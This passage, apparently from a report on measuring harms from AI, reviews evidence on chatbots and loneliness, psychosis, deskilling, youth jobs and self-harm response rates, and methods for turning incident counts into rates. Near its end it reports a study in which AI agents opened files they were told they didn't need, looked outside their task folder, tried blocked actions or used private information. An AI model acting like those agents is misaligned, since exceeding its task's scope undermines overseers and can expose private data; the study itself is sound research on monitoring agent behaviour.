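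Usage logs also usually don't show what people do after a conversation. Two users might describe the same suicide plan and close the app, then one calls a friend and the other makes an attempt. Their conversations may look identical, and only a follow-up interview or a medical record would reveal the difference.

People who stop using a chatbot stop appearing in its logs. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 users seriously anxious in January, and half of them delete it. February's logs would show fewer anxious users even if nobody had recovered. A user who dies and a user who switches to a competitor also look the same in the logs, because both stop sending messages.

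Chatbot usage logs don't include non-users, so a company can't use them to estimate the baseline rate of suicidal planning. It therefore can't tell whether 0.15% of users showing signs of it in a week is more or less than it should expect. The logs also leave out other people affected by a conversation. If Claude tells a user that their partner is "toxic" and the user ends the relationship, the partner may suffer most, and may never have used a chatbot.

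## What do trials, health records and population data show?

A chatbot's usage logs lack a comparison group and information about people's lives outside the chat, and researchers need both to estimate how users would have fared without the chatbot. The most reliable way to form the groups is at random, which makes them alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. A later difference too large to be chance must therefore come from what the researchers assigned each group.

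### Trials that compare one chatbot with another

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

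On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so either change could have come from the chatbot, the season or something else.

On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users, and people assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those free to choose their topics. These differences are tiny. They are also less reliable than most randomised results, because the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which itself depended on the assignment. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the expressive-voice group 6.2, so comparing people who spent six minutes a day means comparing keener-than-average text users with typical expressive-voice users.

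The trial is better known for its findings on heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavier or lighter use. Although they adjusted for loneliness at the start, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT for that reason. Use was also only heavy relative to other participants, since even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

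A larger trial tested whether a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They altered the model's internal activity so that some versions were warm and encouraged a relationship with the user, while others were cold and formal. People talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

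Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended, and increased their wish for future AI companionship by about 6 points. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This estimate is based on questionnaire answers, not diagnoses of addiction.

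Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Talking about emotional subjects left people slightly worse off than talking about politics did, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. The researchers did not randomly assign people between those two groups, though.

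Even an interval as narrow as 0.05 standard deviations leaves room for a lot of statistical harm. Suppose 10% of people score badly enough to count as ill, and scores follow a bell curve. If everyone's score got worse by 0.05 standard deviations, the share would rise to 10.9%. A 5% relative rise, like the one assumed for the invented chatbot, would require a shift of only 0.03, so even a trial of about 2,000 people could not rule out that rise.

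### Trials that compare AI with no AI

Neither of these trials randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that did, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion made no overall difference to loneliness or to people's relationships. With so few participants, the trial could easily have missed an effect several times larger than those above.

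A chatbot designed to help can have a larger effect. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a generative AI app for student well-being, on 486 students at three American institutions. Half got the app and the rest joined a waiting list. After six weeks, the app group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Like the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, this trial provides little evidence about ordinary use of ChatGPT.

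The most direct test of ordinary use is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid half the participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to do so for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The trial ran from May to July 2026 and covered whichever models ChatGPT offered at the time.

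Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day without it. People also saw others in person more often, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from ChatGPT. Their working hours did not change measurably, and the effects on mood and general well-being were not significant.

This is causal evidence that everyday AI use can make people slightly lonelier, but it comes from one trial with some weaknesses. Of the people who gave up AI for two weeks, 14% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. If contented users were more likely to leave the one-day group, those who remained would look lonelier than the full group. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for measured differences between those who stayed and those who left. Participants also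 knew which group they were in, and the trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, which is puzzling because people were free to use AI again. Those who had given it up for longer said they were still using it less, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in use. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years, but not for those who used it more each day.

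The longest study of companion chatbots was observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who stayed closely engaged with chatbots had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with other people accounted for most of the difference. However, the researchers measured engagement, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the study can't show which changed first. Some people might use Character.AI more because they have fewer friends to see.

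### What medical records can show about psychosis

Trials like these are too small to study psychosis, and no ethical researcher would try to provoke it. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) instead used the medical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for notes that mentioned AI and kept only the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

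Chatbot use appeared to have made psychosis worse in 28 patients, a pattern the researchers call "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for unrelated purposes, such as finding recipes. Of the first group, 61% were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use and 18% of those who had used AI for unrelated purposes.

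People in the early stages of psychosis may therefore be especially vulnerable. But a first psychotic episode doesn't mean the patient was previously healthy. Of the 28 patients, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication and 16 had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that a chatbot had triggered new symptoms in three cases and amplified existing ones in 18. Doctors may also ask new patients more questions, which would make them more likely to learn about chatbot use.

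Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The study covered 40 months, 23 of them after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. The excess fits the theory that GPT-4o's flattery reinforced delusions, but growth in ChatGPT's users and in doctors' awareness of the problem could also explain it. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish the cause.

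The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone whose records the researchers searched. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, though Bergson and colleagues say it "converges" with that estimate. The hospital figure includes only patients whose doctors noted a harmful effect at some point in more than three years, while OpenAI's includes users with possible signs of illness, whatever the cause.

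*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes a similar search by psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark. They examined the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism. In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, Aarhus University's *New research* reports. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks staff awareness explains part of the recent increase in recorded cases but that many more go unrecorded, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. If he is right on both points, the records overstate the growth of the problem and understate its size.

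Collections of cases like these can show that a harm occurs and suggest how. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Extracts from his chats show how it did so, but drugs had also contributed to his illness. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

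To test that, researchers would have to compare patients' earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who stayed well. Higher use among the patients would be evidence of harm, but neither record study made this comparison. In the survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 57% of American adults used generative AI for personal purposes, so we would expect more than half of new adult patients to have used a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

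It's also unclear how common most of the suspected harms are. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant papers. Seven were about psychosis; six of those were theoretical, and the other tested chatbots on simulated users. Another 29 were about chatbots as mental health support, but 18 of those only examined the chatbots' answers to written test cases. The reviewers found almost nothing on how often a bad answer harms a real user.

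Only one of the review's 36 papers on dependence was an experiment, the four-week ChatGPT trial. Another surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. The reviewers deliberately left out research on benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### Do doctors and students lose skills?

Colonoscopy offers a close parallel to the earlier example of radiologists who lose skill. Doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after.

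*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized, and the two groups of patients may have differed. It ran from September 2021 to March 2022, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so the later patients came in winter. Each doctor also performed an average of only about 34 of the later examinations.

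Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with a system called GI Genius (version 2), and then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
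|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss among these doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors work alone again. A third study also found no decline in unaided detection, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring. But the study ran for three years, and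 doctors' improvement with practice over that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

Education researchers can randomise more easily than hospitals can. In 2023 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, others with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%.

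Straight after each practice session, the students took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the group without AI. This is good evidence that a chatbot can reduce learning when it gives students the answers, and that a different design can avoid the loss. The trial covered only four sessions and didn't test the students again later, so it doesn't show whether the loss lasted. GPT-4 also got about half of the problems wrong. A current model would make fewer mistakes, so it might mislead students less, but they might also rely on it more.

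Other trials have found that AI tutors improve unaided performance. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a GPT-4 tutor with well-taught physics classes for 194 Harvard students, who learned more than twice as much with the tutor. In Nigeria, World Bank researchers found that a six-week after-school programme using Microsoft's Copilot raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison students got no extra lessons, so some of that gain probably came from the additional teaching time.

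Diel and colleagues consider loss of skill the best supported of the harms they reviewed, although only three of the 15 papers on it were experiments. Studies of critical thinking had conflicting results, and none of the research had tested long-term effects.

### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

Payroll companies and governments already have employment data on millions of people. Even so, economists disagree about whether AI is costing young people jobs.

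Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they put this group's employment 19% below that of its peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that French employers' permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

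Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff and normally replaces the 100 who leave each year. If it cuts hiring by a tenth, it will have 990 staff a year later, a fall of 1%. Hiring in France could therefore drop noticeably before headcount visibly changed. The American figure covers an age group whose members are all replaced every four years, so a fall in hiring soon reduces employment in that group.

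Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, so the decline there may have other causes. A weak economy tends to hurt new workers first. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit software companies at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations in 2025 by comparing jobs within the same company and by leaving out technology firms, and the gap remained. That makes AI a more plausible cause in the United States, but something else could have affected the same jobs.

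All three studies classify workers by occupation and don't measure who used AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their AI use and linked the answers to official pay records. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by no more than about 1%. But a survey of people with jobs can easily miss people whom employers never hired, and young people looking for their first job may lose the most.

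### What a natural experiment can add

In a natural experiment, researchers use an event that exposes some people before others for reasons unrelated to their health. Facebook, for example, opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college before admitting the general public in 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) matched its arrival at 775 colleges with a national survey of students' health.

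They could not simply compare colleges with and without Facebook, because it reached selective colleges first. They compared changes instead:

Effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change at colleges still without it

Suppose depression rises from 20% to 23% at colleges that gain Facebook, and from 15% to 17% at colleges still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 3 − 2, or one percentage point. The subtraction removes the difference in starting levels and anything that affected all students equally, such as a recession. The method assumes that depression would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Facebook.

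Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at their colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that other researchers have found for losing a job. If 10% of students had been above some threshold for illness, a shift of that size in everyone's score would raise the share to 11.6%. The estimate covers each college as a whole, so it includes any effect on students who did not use Facebook, which a trial that assigns individuals would miss. But the result applies to the Facebook of 2004 to 2006, and later versions may have had different effects.

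ChatGPT is harder to study in this way because it became available in most countries at the same time. Italy's regulator created one exception by blocking it for about four weeks in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Many Italians got around the block, so it would have been a poor test of slower effects.

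Another natural experiment offers evidence on whether workers lose skills when they use AI. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model. The agents resolved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant. When it unexpectedly stopped working, those who had used it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it was introduced, which suggests they had learned from its advice. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable natural experiment on chatbots and mental health.

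### Which harms have causal evidence?

The best causal evidence of harm concerns learning. A chatbot that supplies answers can leave students worse at working alone, at least on the same day. Kirk and colleagues showed that making a chatbot warmer increases people's attachment to it, though they found no damage to health after four weeks. There is also causal evidence that everyday use of ChatGPT makes people slightly lonelier, but this finding needs repeating in a trial that keeps similar numbers of people in both groups.

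Researchers have found only associations between AI and several more serious harms, including psychosis after chatbot use, lower well-being among devoted users of companion chatbots, and fewer jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI. The Polish doctors' lower detection rate is also only an association, because the study had no comparison group of clinics that continued without AI. The American employment evidence is the strongest of these because it includes comparisons within companies. The evidence on psychosis is the weakest because nobody has measured whether chatbot users develop it more often than similar non-users, or by how much.

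Lasting depression, cognitive decline and the gradual loss of professional skill may take years to appear, and researchers have not followed people long enough to confirm them or rule them out. The longest of these trials of mental well-being lasted six weeks.

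## How can incident counts be turned into rates and total harm?

Researchers will never run randomised trials on most suspected harms from AI, so they have to estimate them from existing data. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to get rates and totals from public data, including incident counts, and try it on chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### A countable question

The method starts with a "monitoring question", which has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. For self-harm, the question covers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The count is the number of these conversations per calendar year in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. A question about teenagers who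 died would give a far smaller number, and both answers could be correct.

An analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

- direct measurement, such as crash reports that companies must file
- a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and user numbers
- a range from experts, if no data support even a rough estimate
- no estimate at all, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100

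Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. The trends in exposure and in the harm rate together give a class:

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too small or uncertain to judge, the question is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues classify wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors this way. Campaigners have documented about two a year, but nobody has totalled the searches that state and local police run.

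The classes describe only direction, not size. A harm classed as mitigating can still grow in total if exposure rises faster than the rate falls.

### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

No company publishes the number of inadequate responses, so Mengesha and colleagues combined public figures:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025.
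2. About 18% of them were in the United States, or 25 million at the start and 153 million at the end.
3. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots at the start and a little over 60% at the end. Dividing by those shares gives 34 million and 243 million US users of all chatbots.
4. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That makes about 50,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
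5. Adding up the weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The fourth step treats one user in one week as one conversation. Someone who discussed suicide with a chatbot every week would count as 52 conversations a year, while five conversations by one user in the same week would count as one.

The researchers then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly, and applied the same failure rates to every chatbot. With straight-line growth in users during 2025, the calculation looks like this:

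| Period | Conversations | Assumed failure rate | Inadequate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |

Mengesha and colleagues classify the harm as mitigating because its rate fell from 60% to 33%, even though the total rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

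On the same assumptions, inadequate responses peaked at about 630,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 120,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024. The yearly totals don't show this reversal, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

The incident databases contain only a handful of individual cases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had two suicides for 2024 and six cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts for 2025. The OECD's monitor, excluding duplicates and general stories, had one person in 2024 and four in 2025. Most of these cases are people who came to harm, while the estimate counts bad answers whether or not anyone was harmed, so the difference doesn't mean that the databases missed millions of victims.

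At first, the AI model that searched AIID put the 2025 count between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that came from two general stories, one about OpenAI's own statement on users with suicidal thoughts. The higher count therefore can't be used to confirm an estimate that relies on the same statement.

### Which conclusions survive?

The failure rates are the weakest input. They come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Failure rates also vary widely with the test. Anthropic found that one model, Claude Opus 4.1, responded inappropriately to 2.8% of single messages that showed clear risk, but did so in 44% of longer conversations. The figure was 64% when the model had to continue real conversations that older models had begun, sometimes badly. Applied to the 4 million conversations of 2024,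 those rates would give between 110,000 and 2.6 million inadequate responses.

Few sources report failure rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says undesired responses in sensitive situations have "extremely low prevalence" but gives no number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 0.02% of a new model's replies would break the company's mental health rules. That figure is a share of all replies, including those about recipes and code, so it can't replace the 60%.

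The same problem with denominators affects the best audit of real conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that Ash fails to offer crisis resources when they are needed in at most 0.5% of all conversations, but six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% in conversations that involve suicide or self-harm.

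Their wider search of 20,000 conversations found three failures among the 800 that an AI model had flagged. Clinicians judged that 264 of the 800 did not involve self-harm, and excluding those gives a failure rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, all chatbots together would have given only about 22,000 inadequate responses in 2024. General chatbots probably did worse, and the audit checked only whether Ash offered help such as a hotline number.

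Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Assumption | Inadequate responses, 2024 and 2025 | Failure rate, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2.4 million, 4.0 million | 60%, 33% |
| Ordinary failure rates are a hundredth of the test rates | 24,000, 40,000 | 0.6%, 0.3% |
| Only ChatGPT improved, and other chatbots had a third of the conversations in 2025 | 2.4 million, 5.1 million | 60%, 42% |
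| The 2024 model was only about twice as bad as the October 2025 one | 2.4 million, 6.4 million | 60%, 53% |
| 0.3% of users showed signs of suicidal planning each week in 2024 | 4.8 million, 4.0 million | 60%, 33% |

An error that affects both years equally changes the totals but not the trend. This is the main advantage of classifying trends, and it is why the second row still counts as mitigating.

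ChatGPT's rates may well not apply to other chatbots. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. They failed 43.3% of the safety checks, but only 24.9% when the researchers added instructions about teenage users. Two products built on the same model could therefore differ considerably. Even so, if other chatbots also started at 60% and had a third of the conversations in 2025, they could not have cancelled out ChatGPT's assumed improvement.

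The fourth row combines two of OpenAI's other results. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o, the earlier default. In live use, the October model's failure rate was about 65% lower than the August 2025 model's. If both results held for ordinary conversations, the August model would have been worse than GPT-4o, and the overall rate for 2025 would have fallen only slightly. The two results come from different sets of conversations, so this row is only a check on the estimate.

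The last row matters because Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% figure to both years, although OpenAI published it only in October 2025. If the true share in 2024 was above 0.25%, the total fell.

Test scores can also change without a visible difference in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 9.9% of a new model's replies in simulated self-harm conversations broke the rules, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. Live testing showed no increase in undesirable responses, although a small live test could easily miss such an increase.

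The growth in exposure is the most certain result, because it follows mainly from the growth in users. The failure rate probably fell in late 2025, since OpenAI observed an improvement in live use as well as in tests. It is less certain that the yearly total rose, and the estimate of that total could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Mengesha and colleagues allow for some of this by simulation. They assume a 95% chance that each harm estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, and the same chance that each exposure estimate is within a factor of 1.5. This gives weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. These weights aren't ordinary probabilities, because about 82% of the random draws fall under mitigating and the method then moves some of that weight to unclassifiable to reflect doubt about the direction of the harm rate. The factor of two looks too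 small for the totals, since it puts the 2024 figure between 1.2 million and 4.8 million.

### Self-driving cars as a test

The method works better with data on self-driving cars, because US companies must report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly involving property damage. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to under 5.5 even though the number of crashes nearly doubled. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%, although the mileage for 2025 is partly extrapolated.

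The same mileage would reveal much less about deaths. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that severe outcomes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles.

These reports also provide a rare check on the incident databases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AIID's monthly incidents with the collisions that companies had to report to California between January 2019 and February 2025. AIID never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, and shifting the dates by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. Dividing the database's counts by miles driven therefore could not have recovered the real trend.

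A broader index has similar problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that AI use is rising substantially faster than incidents, which would mean the incident rate is falling. But its incident index mixes harms with lawsuits and misuse that companies blocked. Its measure of use includes tokens, the small units of text that models process. An AI agent writing software may use thousands of times as many tokens as one answering a question, so incidents per token could fall even if AI isn't getting safer.

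### Adding severity and duration

Nobody has measured how often an inadequate response leads to harm. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year, which puts a rough upper limit on that rate. If one in every 100 of the estimated 4 million such responses caused a death, chatbots would account for 40,000 of those suicides, which isn't credible. A rate of one in 100,000 would mean 40 deaths, too few to notice in the national total.

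Even with a reliable count of injuries, an analyst would need a way to combine deaths with illnesses. Health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = (deaths × years of life lost per death) + (cases × disability weight × duration in years)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study estimated these weights by describing pairs of people to thousands of survey respondents and asking which person was healthier. Moderate depression has a weight of about 0.4, and a mild anxiety disorder about 0.03.

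Suppose the invented chatbot's 10,000 extra cases are moderate depression lasting six months, and an update also gives a million users mild anxiety for three months:

| Harm | People | Weight | Duration | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 1 | 50 years | 1,000 |
| Moderate depression | 10,000 | 0.4 | 6 months | 2,000 |
| Mild anxiety | 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 3 months | 7,500 |

Duration can matter more than the number of cases. If the depression lasted five years, it would account for 20,000 DALYs. The anxiety weight of 0.03 is for people with a disorder, and people who are more anxious than before but below the threshold for a diagnosis normally count as healthy. If none of the million users reached the threshold, the overall total would fall from 10,500 DALYs to 3,000.

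Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) measure health, so they leave out some of the harms that researchers suspect AI of causing. If a radiologist can no longer read scans without AI, DALYs would count the harm to patients whose tumours the radiologist missed, but not the lost skill itself. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether to leave a partner may lose some autonomy, which DALYs also exclude because it isn't an illness.

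An analyst could invent a weight for lost autonomy, but people would disagree about whether it counts as a loss, since handing over a decision can be a relief. It is probably clearer to report such harms in their own units, such as the number of extra tumours that doctors miss when the AI is switched off. Someone would still have to decide how much these harms matter compared with an illness.

### Harms that have not appeared yet

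Fast growth makes a delayed harm look rarer than it is. Suppose the number of people using a chatbot doubles every year, and each year of use gives 1 in 10,000 of them an illness that appears three years later:

| Year | Users | Cases caused | Cases that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 million | 2,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 million | 4,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 million | 8,000 | 1,000 |

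By the end of the fourth year, the chatbot has caused 15,000 cases, but doctors have seen only 1,000. An investigator who divided that year's cases by that year's users would get 1 in 80,000, which is eight times too low. If use multiplies by g each year and the latency is L years:

Apparent rate = true rate ÷ g^L

ChatGPT has grown faster than this, from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a harm takes about two years to appear, dividing new cases by current users would understate its rate by a factor of more than six.

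The opposite mistake becomes likely when growth stops. In the example, if use levelled off after the fourth year, new cases would keep doubling for three more years. People might blame the latest model for illnesses that an older one caused.

An investigator who knew the latency could divide the 1,000 cases by the 10 million users of the first year and get the correct rate, 1 in 10,000. But if the illness appeared at once, the correct rate would be 1 in 80,000, and dividing by first-year users would exaggerate the danger eightfold. The best way to tell whether the illness is delayed is to follow the earliest users separately and see whether their risk rises with time.

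Reporting delays also make recent counts too low, but this error is easier to correct. The self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied took an average of 170 days to be reported. If a database usually had 40% of a month's incidents after a certain time, eight incidents recorded by then would suggest a true total of about 20. This correction requires past experience with AI, which researchers don't yet have for illnesses that take years to develop.

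### Following a defined group

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing a group in advance and recording everything that happens to it. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, did this with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. They created 200 agents based on nine models and gave each the same 18 data-analysis tasks, for a total of 3,600 task runs.

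Jiang and Colditz wanted to know whether agents that look at unnecessary files are more likely to explore outside their assignment. They called an agent "curious" if it opened a file in its task folder that it had been told it didn't need. They called it "probing" if it then looked outside the folder, inspected the computer, tried something the system blocked or used private information it had found. They did not tell agents to do any of these things or forbid them from opening the extra files.

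Agents were curious in 834 tasks (23%) and probed in 641 (18%). Because the researchers logged every task, these are true rates for the group and don't depend on anyone noticing or reporting the behavior. Within a task, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for agents that had already been curious as for those that had not, after adjusting for the model, the task and the agent's progress. The confidence interval runs from 1.08 to 3.55, so the true association could be slight or very strong.

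If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid an estimated 25% of probing events, with an interval of 5% to 38%. A company might try this by limiting which files an agent can open. But some agents may interpret tasks more freely from the start, which would lead them both to open extra files and to look outside the folder. Limiting file access would then do little to reduce probing. Agents showed curiosity in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the rest, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. This is only weak evidence against a causal link, because a link of the estimated size would have reduced probing by only about a tenth.

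In a second group of 106 agents, those that had checked their data more often in earlier tasks were less likely to get the next answer wrong. Jiang and Colditz estimate that wrong or missing answers would have fallen by 7% if every agent had checked as often as the top quarter did, but the interval around that estimate includes zero.

Both studies took place in an artificial environment with a fixed set of tasks, and Jiang and Colditz say the frequencies may differ for agents in real use. The studies measured unwanted behaviour and wrong answers, not harm to people.

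## Harmful compared with what, and what do false alarms cost?

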